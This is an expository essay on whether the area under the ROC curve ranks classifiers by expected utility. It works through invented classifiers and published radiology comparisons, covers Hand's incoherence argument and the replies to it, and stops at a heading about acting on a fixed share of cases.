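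When a user starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each step labels one more group of cases positive. The operating point moves up by the fraction of all positives that are in that group and right by the fraction of all negatives that are in it. The step raises expected utility if the rise is more than m times the run. Most curves start steep and flatten out, so the user does best to keep lowering the threshold until the slope has fallen to m.

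Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain that the slope of the ROC curve at a given score equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that score is among positives as among negatives. They use the example of a glaucoma test that measures eye pressure on a scale from 0 to 50. A pressure of 30 is about twice as common in diseased eyes as in normal ones, and a pressure of 20 is about half as common, so the slope is about 2 at a cut-off of 30 and about ½ at a cut-off of 20. If missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 30 in a population where one eye in 21 has glaucoma and 20 in a clinic where one in six does.

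Multiplying the likelihood ratio by π/(1-π) gives the odds that a case with that score is positive. Stopping where the slope equals m therefore means labelling a case positive when its probability of being positive exceeds the cost share c.

People used the curve this way long before it was used in machine learning. Swets and colleagues trace the ROC curve to signal detection theory, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox developed for electronic signals in 1954 and psychologists later adopted. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976) applied the theory's expected-value calculation to medical imaging. They defined the average net benefit of a diagnostic test as πD+ t − (1-π)D- f minus an overhead for the test's price, complications and radiation dose. The benefit is greatest where the slope of the curve is m.

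Metz and colleagues measure the benefit against leaving the patient untested and untreated, except that treatment is the default for someone a rabid dog may have bitten. They also warn that adding up costs is only an approximation when the costs include a risk of death, since a person can die only once, but the approximation is good while the risks are small. Charles Metz explained the cost-benefit method again in a 1978 introduction to ROC analysis, to which Dyrland and colleagues refer readers for the correct use of the curve.

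A curve measured on real cases may have dips. A line sliding down never touches the bottom of a dip first, so nobody should operate there, whatever m is. The points that some line can touch first make up the convex hull of the curve. Flach, in *ROC analysis and evaluation metrics for machine learning*, draws the hull around the results of several learning algorithms to see which has the highest accuracy at each class balance. With equally common classes, the decision-tree learner C4.5 was most accurate, at about 82%. A support vector machine was most accurate with four times as many positives as negatives, at about 84%, and the rule learner CN2 with four times as many negatives as positives, at about 86%. When fewer than 9% of cases were positive, labelling everything negative was more accurate than any of the algorithms.

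### Area that changes no decision

The AUC is the equally weighted average of the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, whereas expected utility depends on the TPR at only one FPR, the one where the classifier operates. Improving the ROC curve elsewhere increases the AUC, but it increases expected utility only if a point on the improved part has higher utility than the current operating point.

A small decision tree in Flach's slides shows this happening. It sorts ten positives and ten negatives into four groups, which contain, from highest score to lowest, 4 positives and 1 negative, 3 and 1, 2 and 3, and 1 and 5. If positives matter three times as much as negatives, m is 1/3, and the best policy labels every group positive except the lowest. The tree's split between the first and third groups then affects no decision. Removing it leaves a single group of 6 positives and 4 negatives and lowers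 the AUC from 0.79 to 0.73, without changing the label assigned to any of the 20 examples.

Pruning would hurt a different user, one to whom both classes matter equally, because the best t − f would fall from 0.5 with the full tree to 0.4 with the pruned one. Flach's warning that pruning harms the ranking is therefore sensible advice for a developer who does not know who will use the tree. A user who knows that m is 1/3 has no reason to choose the full tree for its larger area.

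### Curves that do not cross

Suppose one ROC curve lies above another at every FPR strictly between 0 and 1. For any point on the lower curve in that range, the upper curve has a higher TPR at the same FPR, and therefore a higher t − m f for every m. The upper curve also has the larger area, so the AUC ranks the two classifiers in the same order as expected utility does under every utility matrix, except when their utilities tie. They tie, for example, when positives are so rare that the best choice with either classifier is to flag nobody.

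This assumes that no classifier is more expensive or harmful to use than another. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compared four combinations of X-ray film and screen whose radiation doses differed by up to a factor of about four. Two needed essentially the same dose, so he could call the one with the higher curve clearly superior. For combinations with different doses, the curves show only how much the extra radiation improves detection, and someone still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the harm.

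ROC curves cannot cross in the simplest model of signal detection, where the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same spread. Two classifiers can differ there only in the distance between the means of the two distributions, and a greater distance raises the whole curve. Ranking such classifiers by area is therefore correct under any utility matrix. This helps to explain why Swets and colleagues, who insist that thresholds must suit the costs, are content to measure accuracy by the area. They remark that measured curves usually differ little in shape from the ideal, and to the extent that this is true, the AUC ranks classifiers correctly.

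Metz thought that ROC curves could cross but that this was uncommon. When they do cross, he says, the choice between classifiers must depend on the prevalence and the costs, because these determine where on the curve the decision maker should operate.

### Three classifiers whose curves cross

Three invented classifiers, P, Q and R, show how large the disagreement between AUC and expected utility can be. Each assigns two or three distinct scores, so its ROC curve consists of straight lines between a few corner points. All three classify the same 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Correctly classifying a positive has utility 3 and correctly classifying a negative has utility 1, so m is 0.9 × 1 / (0.1 × 3) = 3.

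| Classifier | Corner points (FPR, TPR) | AUC | Best use | Gain over flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (0.4, 1) | 0.80 | Flag nobody | 0 |
| R | (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | 0.78 | Flag 140 cases, 50 of them positive | 60 |
| P | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.75 | Flag 150 cases, 60 of them positive | 90 |

The AUC ranks the three in reverse order of expected utility. P gains 180 from catching 60 positives and loses 90 to false alarms, for a net gain of 90. Q can catch all 100 positives for a gain of 300, but only with 360 false alarms, for a net loss of 60. A stricter threshold does not help, because the 460 cases that Q would flag all have the same score. Each has a 22% chance of being positive, which is below the cost share c of 25%, so flagging them loses utility on average.

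The curves of P and Q cross at an FPR of 0.27. P's curve is higher to the left of the crossing, by an area of 0.047, and Q's is higher to the right, by an area of 0.097. Q has the larger AUC because of the region to the right, where a user with m = 3 would never choose an operating point.

The right order depends on m:

| Exchange rate m | Order by expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.75 | Q, R, P |
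| 0.75 to 1.33 | Q, P, R |
| 1.33 to 1.67 | P, Q, R |
| 1.67 to 5 | P, R, Q |

Only the top row ranks P and R in the same order as the AUC. At a prevalence of 10%, that row applies when catching a positive is worth between 12 and 45 times as much as clearing a negative. At slopes below 0.2, P and R tie because the best use of either is to flag everyone. At slopes above 5, R is no better than flagging nobody, and above 6 neither is P.

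We can infer little about a classifier's utility at a given m from its AUC. For example, P's highest value of t − m f at m = 3 is 0.3, and a curve without dips can have the same maximum with any AUC from 0.65 to 0.92. The AUC is 0.65 for a classifier that catches 30% of positives with no false alarms and cannot tell the other cases apart. It is 0.92 for a curve that starts at the same point (f = 0, t = 0.3), rises with slope 3 until t = 1, and then stays there.

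A classifier with a high AUC can also be no better than flagging nobody. When m is above 1, an ROC curve that follows the line t = m f up to t = 1 never gives a higher expected utility than flagging nobody, and its area is 1 − 1/(2m). That area is 0.83 for m = 3 and 0.98 for m = 24.75, the exchange rate in the clinical example, where 1% of the population is positive and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

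### A proof for every exchange rate

Dyrland and colleagues state that the AUC leads to some wrong comparisons in every classification problem. They support this with two remarks and a drawn example, and leave a full treatment to later work. First, they say that a decision maker should use the threshold with the highest expected utility, so the other points on the curve, and averages over them, are irrelevant. Second, they say that someone who wants a classifier for several problems with different utilities should average the utility matrices, which again gives a single matrix and a single best threshold. The second remark assumes that all the problems must use the same threshold.

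The drawing shows two crossing ROC curves for m = 0.25. This is the exchange rate when the classes are balanced and positives matter four times as much as negatives, or when 80% of cases are positive and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The curve with clearly more area under it touches a lower line of equal expected utility, so its best expected utility is lower.

The general claim is true, but neither remark proves it, because a metric calculated partly from irrelevant points could still happen to rank classifiers correctly. The drawing doesn't prove it either, because it covers only one value of m. A proof needs only simple curves. A classifier whose ROC curve has a single corner at (f, t) has an AUC of (1 + t − f)/2. The proof has three cases.

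**m above 1.** Compare a cautious classifier, with its corner at (0, a), and an eager one, with its corner at (b, a + b + e). Here a, b and e are positive and add up to no more than 1. The cautious classifier has an AUC of (1 + a)/2 and the eager one has (1 + a + e)/2, so the AUC favours the eager one. The best t − m f of the cautious classifier is a. At its corner, the eager classifier has

a + b + e − m b = a − [(m − 1)b − e],

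which is less than a whenever e is below (m − 1)b. The eager classifier's other options are flagging nobody, for 0, and flagging everyone, for 1 − m, which is negative. Its expected utility is therefore lower than the cautious classifier's. Since (m − 1)b is above zero, a suitable e always exists.

For example, let m = 1.1, and suppose the cautious classifier has its corner at (0, 0.5) and the eager one at (0.2, 0.71). The eager classifier has the higher AUC, 0.755 against 0.750, but the lower t − m f, 0.49 against 0.50. For classifiers with a single corner, the AUC weights TPR and FPR equally. Whenever the utility gives FPR more weight than TPR, some changes to the corner raise the AUC and lower the utility.

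When m is below 1, we can swap the names of the two classes and reverse the order of the scores. This doesn't change which positive–negative pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUC stays the same. The exchange rate becomes 1/m, which is above 1, so the argument for that case applies. Swapping the names back turns the cautious classifier into one that catches every positive with an FPR of 1 − a, and the eager classifier into one with an FPR of 1 − a − b − e and a TPR of 1 − b.

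When m = 1, AUC ranks classifiers with one corner correctly, because their AUC is (1 + t − f)/2, which increases with t − f. AUC can misorder a pair if one of them has two corners. For example, R has a higher AUC than P (0.78 against 0.75), but its highest t − f is lower (0.4 against 0.5).

If both kinds of mistake lower utility and both classes occur, m is a positive number and one of the three cases applies. So the AUC is not a consistent ranking under any such utility matrix, at any prevalence. If one kind of mistake doesn't lower utility, the AUC is trivially consistent. For example, when false alarms don't lower utility, flagging everyone is the best use of any classifier, so all classifiers tie.

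If ROC curves have no dips, the pair of classifiers that AUC misorders cannot be the same for every exchange rate m. If one classifier were at least as good as another for every m, its curve would never lie below the other's, so its AUC could not be smaller. The classifier with the higher AUC is therefore the better choice for some m, though possibly not for any that a given user will face.

When a classifier gives only labels, its ROC curve has one corner and its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. On any one test set, ranking such classifiers by AUC therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility under some utility matrix.

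### Where fitted curves cross

P, Q and R are invented, and curves from real tests may cross in places that don't matter. In *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, Halpern, Albert and colleagues proposed comparing diagnostic tests by the utility of each at its best operating point, and reanalysed three published comparisons from radiology. In their model, the scores of both classes follow normal distributions that may differ in spread. The distance between the averages and the ratio of the spreads determine each curve. Two curves with different ratios always cross exactly once, so crossing is the usual case in this model, despite Metz's impression from looking at graphs.

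The fitted numbers for the three comparisons put the crossings in very different places.

| Comparison | AUCs | FPR where the curves cross | Better test by expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium scans for a source of infection, at two hospitals | 0.767 and 0.680 | 0.83 | The one with the higher AUC, for every m |
| CT scans of the head, read with and without the patient's history | 0.986 and 0.939 | 0.005 | With history until m is about 24, then without |
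| Two Doppler ultrasound measures of narrowed kidney arteries | 0.926 and 0.798 | Above 0.999 | The one with the higher AUC, for every m |

In the gallium comparison, the hospital with the lower AUC has a slightly higher curve beyond an FPR of 0.83. This advantage is useless because the curves there run below their convex hulls. Anyone willing to accept that many false positives would do better to label every patient positive or use a stricter threshold.

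The crossing in the CT comparison affects which way of reading the scans is better. At m = 50, the best t − m f is about 0.44 for readings without the history and 0.37 for readings with it, although the AUC is clearly higher with the history. Halpern and colleagues compared utilities only for m between 0.1 and 3, because they thought a test is probably not relevant to decisions outside that range. But m is 24 at a prevalence of 4% if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and both ways of reading the scans would then still be worth about half as much as a perfect test.

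However, the evidence for this reversal is weak. It depends on FPRs below 1%, where a study has almost no false positives unless it includes many hundreds of normal scans. The curves in that range therefore come mostly from the assumption of normal distributions.

The same reanalysis shows a problem with comparing the TPRs of two tests at the same FPR, a common alternative to comparing AUCs. For the CT scans at m = 0.1, the best operating point has an FPR of 0.18 with the history and 0.56 without it, so a comparison at any shared FPR would judge at least one of the two at a threshold other than its best one. The formula for m in Metz and colleagues is correct, but the version that Halpern and colleagues print inverts the prevalence odds. This error doesn't affect their results, because they use a range of slopes directly.

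## Hand's objection and the replies to it

Whatever the exchange rate, the AUC ranks some classifiers in the wrong order, but a developer often has to choose a classifier before anyone knows the exchange rate. For example, a bank's losses on bad loans depend on the future state of the economy, and clinics that buy the same diagnostic tool may see different patients. The usual defence of the AUC is that it suits this developer because it averages over all the thresholds that users might need.

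Adams and Hand (1999), in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, replied that anyone who uses the AUC in this way is assuming complete ignorance of how bad the two kinds of mistake are. People usually know something about this. If a disease is fatal and a harmless drug cures it, missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that the AUC does correspond to an average over possible costs, but the costs averaged are different for each classifier.

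### From the cost of errors to the AUC

Hand starts with the loss at a single threshold. Correct labels cost nothing, a miss costs D+ and a false alarm costs D-. If we choose the units so that D+ and D- add up to 1, a false alarm costs c, the cost share, and a miss costs 1 − c. (Hand's own c is the cost of a miss.) At a threshold s, where the true-positive rate is t(s) and the false-positive rate is f(s), the average loss per case is

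(1-c)π(1 − t(s)) + c(1-π)f(s).

The first term is the loss from misses and the second is the loss from false alarms. On any one test set, the classifier with the lower total loss has the higher expected utility.

Next, Hand finds the threshold that minimizes the loss for each cost share c. This threshold is the score at which a case's probability of being positive equals c. It depends on the classifier, because two classifiers can give the same score to groups of cases with very different shares of positives.

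A developer who does not know the cost share c can describe their beliefs about it with a probability distribution. They find the lowest loss for each value of c and average these losses over the distribution. Hand also lets the weights in this average reflect how much is at stake, so a use in which the two mistakes cost 50 and 5 counts five times as much as one in which they cost 10 and 1.

The last step is a change of variable. For any one classifier, each cost share has its own best threshold, so a distribution over cost shares can be rewritten as a distribution over thresholds, and vice versa. Hand lets the thresholds follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, which is the same as drawing a case at random from the whole population and using its score as the threshold. That threshold is best for a cost share equal to the drawn case's probability of being positive, so c now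 stands for this probability.

The term for misses contains the factor 1 − c, which is now the probability that the drawn case is negative. Averaging (1 − c)(1 − t(s)) over all cases therefore gives the share of negatives, 1 − π, times the average of 1 − t(s) over the negatives. Since 1 − t(s) is the share of positives that score below s, that average is the chance that a random positive scores below a random negative, which is 1 − AUC. Misses therefore contribute π(1-π)(1-AUC) to the average loss. False alarms contribute the same amount, because c is the probability that the drawn case is positive and f(s) is the share of negatives that score above it. The total is

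expected minimum loss = 2π(1-π)(1-AUC).

A classifier with a higher AUC does have a lower average loss, but this does not prove the usual defence of AUC, because the average uses different cost shares for different classifiers. The cost shares are the probabilities that the classifier's own scores imply. If a classifier cannot tell the classes apart, every case has probability π, so the average covers only uses in which the cost share is π. For a perfect classifier, the cost share is always 0 or 1.

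The derivation assumes an ROC curve without dips. For a curve with dips, the formula holds for the area under the convex hull instead. One of Hand's example curves has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, but the area under its hull is 0.75.

### Costs that depend on the classifier

The invented classifiers P and Q show how much the costs can differ. Each sorts cases into only two groups. P's upper group contains 60% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, while Q's contains all of the positives and 40% of the negatives. If half of all cases are positive, P's upper group makes up 35% of cases, and 0.3/0.35, or 85.7%, of its members are positive. The same calculation for the other groups gives the cost shares used for each classifier in Hand's average.

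| Classifier | Cost share | Share of uses | Lowest loss at that cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.857 | 35% | 0.071 |
| P | 0.308 | 65% | 0.154 |
| Q | 0.714 | 70% | 0.143 |
| Q | 0 | 30% | 0 |

The average loss is 0.125 for P and 0.100 for Q, as the formula gives for AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80. But the two averages are over different groups of users. P's group is mostly users who find misses worse than false alarms, while Q's is mostly users who find false alarms worse, along with some who don't mind false alarms at all.

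We can also calculate each classifier's loss under the other's costs, and the loss from using no classifier and giving everyone the same answer, whichever of the two is better.

| Costs used | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Loss with no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those implied by P's scores | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Those implied by Q's scores | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Each classifier looks better under the other's costs than under its own. Under its own costs, each is exactly as good as giving everyone the same answer. This is because the cost share equals the probability of being positive in one of the classifier's two groups, and at that cost share flagging the group or not gives the same expected loss. If it is the upper group, the user can flag nobody without adding to the loss, and if it is the lower group, the user can flag everybody. Q's loss is lower because Q is judged in uses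 where a constant answer does little harm, not because Q prevents more harm.

Hand gives a similar pair of curves, both with an AUC of 0.75. The implied distribution puts a weight of about 0.7 on the two mistakes being equally serious for one curve, and zero weight on this for the other. He calls this absurd, since the harm done by a mistake doesn't depend on which algorithm made it. He compares it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

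Hand thought that nobody had noticed this problem before, though he and Robert Till had pointed out in 2001 that the AUC weights thresholds by the classifier's own scores. Hilden had already called the AUC an inconsistent criterion in *The Area under the ROC Curve and Its Competitors* (1991), because diagnostic tests with indistinguishable clinical impacts may have different areas. For example, a classifier with Hand's dipped curve and one whose curve is the convex hull of that curve are equally useful to every user who knows the costs and picks the best threshold, but their AUCs are 0.5 and 0.75.

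### Whether one set of costs could fit every classifier

Hand finds one set of weights that reproduces the AUC and shows that these weights vary between classifiers, but other weights might also reproduce it. For example, a cost share of 0.5 in every use also gives P a loss of 0.125 and Q a loss of 0.100. A defender of the AUC could therefore say that using it amounts to evaluating both classifiers at the same cost share of 0.5.

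This doesn't work for R, the third invented classifier, which has three groups. At a cost share of 0.5, R's loss is 0.15, but the formula gives 0.11 for its AUC of 0.78. Perhaps some more complicated distribution of cost shares would still rank all classifiers as the AUC does.

No single distribution of cost shares can make average loss rank all classifiers in the same order as AUC. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin for each patient to decide whether P or Q examines the scan, and uses the resulting probability of disease as the score. A doctor who knows the cost share will apply P's best threshold to P's patients and Q's best threshold to Q's patients, so the expected loss is halfway between those of P and Q. This is true at every cost share, so averaging over any distribution of cost shares can never make the coin toss better than both classifiers. Yet its AUC is 0.82, higher than P's 0.75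 and Q's 0.80. The increase comes from pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient in which P scored one and Q the other, because the diseased patient has the higher score in 87% of them.

So the AUC ranks the coin toss above the better of P and Q, whatever the distribution of cost shares. If P and Q tie, the hospital can make the coin toss worse than both by giving random scores to a few patients, as long as the classifiers are of some use at those costs. The coin toss will still have the highest AUC. Preferring the coin toss also violates the independence axiom.

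The AUC can still pick the best classifier. If half of all cases are positive and every cost share is equally likely, the average loss at the best thresholds is 0.071 for Q, 0.091 for P and 0.092 for R. The AUC correctly ranks Q first, but it wrongly ranks R ahead of P.

Hand concludes that an evaluator can give all classifiers the same distribution of false-positive rates or the same distribution of costs, but not both. He thinks the distribution of costs should be the same, because costs are part of the problem, whereas the user chooses the false-positive rate. His H-measure therefore uses the same distribution of costs for all classifiers.

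### Thresholds that ignore the costs

Hand's derivation assumes that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) rejects this assumption as too optimistic. Users may never have heard of ROC curves, and a threshold that is best on the validation data may not be best on new cases.

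Flach and colleagues propose a different average. They draw the cost share from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and, separately, use the score of a randomly drawn case as the threshold, so the threshold doesn't depend on the cost share. They also make the two costs add up to 2 instead of 1, so that with equal costs the loss is the same as the error rate. This doubles the scale of the losses compared with Hand's, and his formula becomes 4π(1-π)(1-AUC) in their paper.

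Since the cost share is 0.5 on average and does not affect the threshold, the two mistakes are equally costly on average at every threshold, and the expected loss there is the error rate. What remains is to average the error rate over the thresholds. With probability π the drawn case is positive, and then on average half of the positives and a share 1 − AUC of the negatives score above it. With probability 1 − π it is negative, and then a share AUC of the positives and half of the negatives score above it. Putting these together gives

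expected loss = 2π(1-π)(1-AUC) + (π² + (1-π)²)/2.

The second term is the same for all classifiers on a given test set, so AUC and this expected loss give the same ranking. The average is computed the same way for every classifier, because the cost share is uniform and every case is equally likely to set the threshold.

An example with five cases, three of them positive, shows the loss caused by choosing thresholds at random. The classifier ranks all three positives above both negatives, so its AUC is 1. There are six possible thresholds, one for each number of cases flagged, from zero to five. In this example, Flach and colleagues average over prevalence as well as costs, so the loss at each threshold is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

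| Cases flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The average is 7/24, or about 0.29, although a user who flagged three cases would make no mistakes. As the number of cases grows, the expected loss of a perfect ranking falls towards 1/4, and that of the worst possible ranking is 3/4.

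A loss of 1/4 is large. If half of all cases are positive, someone who knows the costs but has no classifier can flag everyone when misses are the worse mistake and no one when false alarms are. Averaged over a uniform cost share, this strategy also loses 1/4. A perfect ranking with random thresholds therefore does no better than knowing the costs and having no classifier. P and Q do worse, with losses of 0.375 and 0.35.

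Users who will never learn their costs can also do much better than this. Their expected loss at any threshold equals the error rate there, so they should always use the threshold with the lowest error rate. This agrees with the advice of Dyrland and colleagues to average the utility matrices. With half of all cases positive, these users would have an expected loss of only 0.25 with P and 0.20 with Q. Their exchange rate would be 1, at which the AUC wrongly ranks R above P.

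The reply's mathematics is sound, and real thresholds are often not the best ones. But a user who estimates the best threshold from limited data will usually choose one close to it. Drawing the threshold at random from the scores of all the cases makes the 1st percentile as likely as the percentile the user was aiming for. Defending the AUC on the ground that thresholds are imperfect would require evidence that real thresholds are spread out like this.

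### A metric for each way of choosing a threshold

In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) generalize the reply. They argue that scores have an expected loss only given a threshold choice method, a rule for turning scores into decisions. If the cost share is uniform, each method makes the expected loss equal to a known metric or to a simple function of one. For methods in the table that use a score's value, the score is the probability of being positive.

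| How users set the threshold | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always at the same score | Error rate at that score |
| At a random number between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error of the scores |
| At the cost share c | Brier score |
| To flag a random share of cases | π(1-π)(1-2AUC) + 1/2 |
| To flag a share 1 − c of cases | π(1-π)(1-2AUC) + 1/3 |
| At the best threshold for c | Refinement loss |

The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the score and the true label, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The Brier score is the average squared difference. Refinement loss, calculated here from the convex hull, is the part of the Brier score that would remain if the scores were accurate probabilities. The fourth row is the 2011 result in a shorter form.

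One example in the paper compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same data. Naive Bayes has the higher AUC, 0.791 against 0.671, but a worse Brier score, 0.328 against 0.231 (lower is better).

| How users set the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the cost share c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share 1 − c of cases | 0.188 | 0.248 |
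| At the best threshold for c | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes ranks the cases better than the tree, so it is the better choice for anyone who uses only the order of the scores. Its scores are poor probabilities, however, and anyone who treats them as probabilities would do better with the tree. For someone who knows the costs and has enough data to find the best threshold, naive Bayes has less than half the tree's expected loss.

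The methods in the fourth and fifth rows of the list both lead to the AUC, but they make different assumptions about users. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that when users flag a random share of cases, the AUC gives the right ranking for any distribution of costs, not just a uniform one. They thank Hand for suggesting this extension of the 2011 result. The extension makes the reply more general, and also shows how little it depends on costs. A hospital where a miss is always 100 times as bad as a false alarm would get the same ranking as one where a false alarm is always 100 times as bad as a miss, because neither considers costs when it sets its threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that a complete lack of information about costs "will hardly ever be the case".

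A better defence of the AUC assumes that the user flags a share 1 − c of cases, where c is the false alarms' share of the combined cost of the two mistakes. It is better because the threshold then responds to the costs. If misses account for 90% of the combined cost, the user flags 90% of cases. Whatever the AUC, this method lowers the expected loss by 1/6 compared with flagging a random share. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think it makes sense when the order of the scores is reliable but their values are not. They note that it amounts to spacing the scores evenly between 0 and 1 and treating them as probabilities.

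This method is still crude. If half of all cases are positive and the classifier ranks them perfectly, a user who flags 90% of cases catches every positive in the first 50%, and the other 40% are all false alarms. Because of such errors, the expected loss is 1/12 even with a perfect ranking. At this prevalence, the AUC has to be above 2/3 before a user of this method does better than someone who knows the costs but has no classifier. The link to the AUC also depends on a uniform distribution of cost shares, which random flagging does not require.

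Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reasonably argue that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores. By that standard, the AUC is the right metric for two particular ways of using them, and the paper presents no evidence about how common either is. It argues against relying on best thresholds mostly because thresholds from different rounds of cross-validation may disagree, and even a large validation set can give a misleading one. These are good reasons to expect real losses to be higher than refinement loss, which the paper treats as an optimistic limit, but they don't show that losses will follow the AUC instead.

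### The argument without costs

Part of the exchange is about whether classification has to involve costs at all. In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) try to show that the incoherence remains without any mention of costs. They had reason to think the matter important, since their literature search suggested that more than 6,000 papers a year were using the AUC and that about half of all papers with ROC curves summarised them with it.

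Hand and Anagnostopoulos convert every classifier's scores into accurate probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. Someone will later choose a threshold on this scale, so the evaluator has only a distribution of likely thresholds. The evaluator judges each classifier by the share of cases it labels correctly, averaged over that distribution. Hand and Anagnostopoulos insist that the distribution must be the same for all classifiers. It would be irrational, they say, to expect a threshold of 0.9 if the classifier is a logistic regression but not if it is a random forest.

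If the thresholds instead follow the classifier's own scores, the average share of correct labels is

π²/2 + (1-π)²/2 + 2π(1-π)AUC.

So ranking by AUC again means using a different distribution for each classifier. If half of all cases are positive, it means expecting a threshold of 0.857 in 35% of uses of P and 0.714 in 70% of uses of Q.

The formula also equals 1 minus the expected loss of Flach and colleagues, so the two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether the thresholds have the same distribution for every classifier. The distribution is the same if we describe a threshold by the share of cases it flags, because every share is equally likely, but it can differ between classifiers if we describe a threshold by a probability. For example, a user who flags the top 20% of cases is acting on a probability of 0.857 with P and 0.714 with Q. A user who flags every case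 with a probability above 0.8 flags 35% of cases with P and none with Q.

For most decisions about individuals, the probability is the better description. A patient with a 30% chance of having a disease should get the same treatment whichever classifier produced the estimate, unless something else has changed. When a clinic has room for a fixed number of patients, for example, the decision about one patient depends on the scores of the others. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept this and agree that the AUC is coherent for this kind of screening.

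Leaving out costs weakens the argument in one respect. If all that matters is the share of correct labels and the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is always 0.5, so there is no range of thresholds to average over. People choose other thresholds because one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and then the share of correct labels is the wrong measure. The cost-free version does show that the problem isn't an artefact of Hand's loss function. But the reason to use the same probability threshold for every classifier is still that it equals the cost share, which depends on the classification problem.

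Hand and Anagnostopoulos also answer the 2011 reply by Flach and colleagues. They accept that the AUC is coherent if users choose thresholds as that reply describes, but they doubt that this is often useful. In screening, for example, it would mean assuming that a programme is as likely to follow up almost nobody as almost everybody. This is a fair objection, since a programme's budget usually rules out most of that range before anyone compares classifiers.

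By then, the two sides disagreed less. An earlier draft of the 2012 paper, *Threshold Choice Methods*, had presented its results as vindicating the AUC against Hand's claims. The published version says that Hand objected to the AUC only when users choose the best threshold, and that people who cite him as showing the AUC to be fundamentally flawed have misread him. Hand and Anagnostopoulos thank Flach for a discussion that helped them refine their paper, but they still recommend replacing the AUC because they consider it either incoherent or based on an assumption that seldom fits.

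## Decisions for which AUC is the right measure

The AUC misorders classifiers when users judge each case separately, by comparing its probability of being positive with a cost share. But for some users, what they do about one case depends on the scores of the others. The AUC is an expected utility in two problems of this kind: picking the positive out of a pair, and choosing which cases to act on when the number is limited but not yet known.

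### Picking the positive out of a pair

Suppose someone sees two cases, knows that exactly one is positive, and has to say which. The obvious rule is to pick the case with the higher score and toss a coin if the scores are equal. If the two cases are a random positive and a random negative, this rule succeeds with a probability equal to the AUC. A wrong pick mislabels both cases, so a right pick gains D+ + D- over a wrong one. Measured against picking wrongly every time, the expected utility per pair is

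(D+ + D-) × AUC.

Only the sum of the two gains matters, and prevalence has no effect, so the AUC ranks classifiers correctly under every utility matrix. Of the three invented classifiers, P succeeds on 75 of every 100 pairs, R on 78 and Q on 80.

The AUC's higher ranking of a coin toss between P and Q made no sense for separate decisions, but it is correct here. When half of its patients are diseased, the hospital that tosses a coin for each patient would pick the diseased one in 82% of pairs. In half of the pairs, P scores one patient and Q the other, so the choice uses both classifiers and is no longer a lottery between P's result and Q's.

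Psychologists set people this task in two-alternative forced-choice experiments. An observer gets two stimuli, one of pure noise and one with a signal added, and has to say which contains the signal. A general reluctance to say yes doesn't affect the observer's success rate, since one of the two must be chosen. Hanley and McNeil credit David Green and John Swets with showing that this success rate equals the area under the ROC curve.

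Medical researchers generally use a cheaper design, in which a reader rates a shuffled series of images one at a time. Hanley and McNeil explain that calculating the area from these ratings amounts to pairing normal and abnormal images at random and working out which one in each pair the reader would have chosen. They mention a recognition-memory experiment by Green and Moses that confirmed the equivalence. Hanley and McNeil's CT reader should therefore pick the abnormal image in about 89% of pairs, or slightly more, because a direct comparison might break ties that the five-point scale produces. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings has an area of 0.911.

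Vision researchers still rely on the result. In *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, observers pressed one of four keys, from "likely-no" to "likely-yes". The researchers summarised their performance by the area under the ROC curve, which they treated as equivalent to the percentage correct in a forced-choice task.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to pick the positive case out of a pair. *A Note on the Area under the Gains Chart* (Lloyd, 2018) describes a banknote classifier with an AUC of 0.875, which could tell the fake note from the genuine one in 87.5% of pairs. But a cashier usually holds a single note and has no guarantee that the next one is of the other kind. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of CT scans of the colon, rejects the pairwise interpretation of AUC for clinical use because patients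 don't come to clinics in pairs.

Some decisions do involve natural pairs. For example, a surgeon may know that one of a patient's two kidneys is diseased and need to find out which. But the two kidneys are the same age and are imaged on the same scanner, whereas the AUC is calculated from pairs that mix different patients. The success rate on natural pairs could therefore be higher or lower than the AUC, and anyone who faces such pairs should measure it on them directly.

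### Acting on a fixed share of cases

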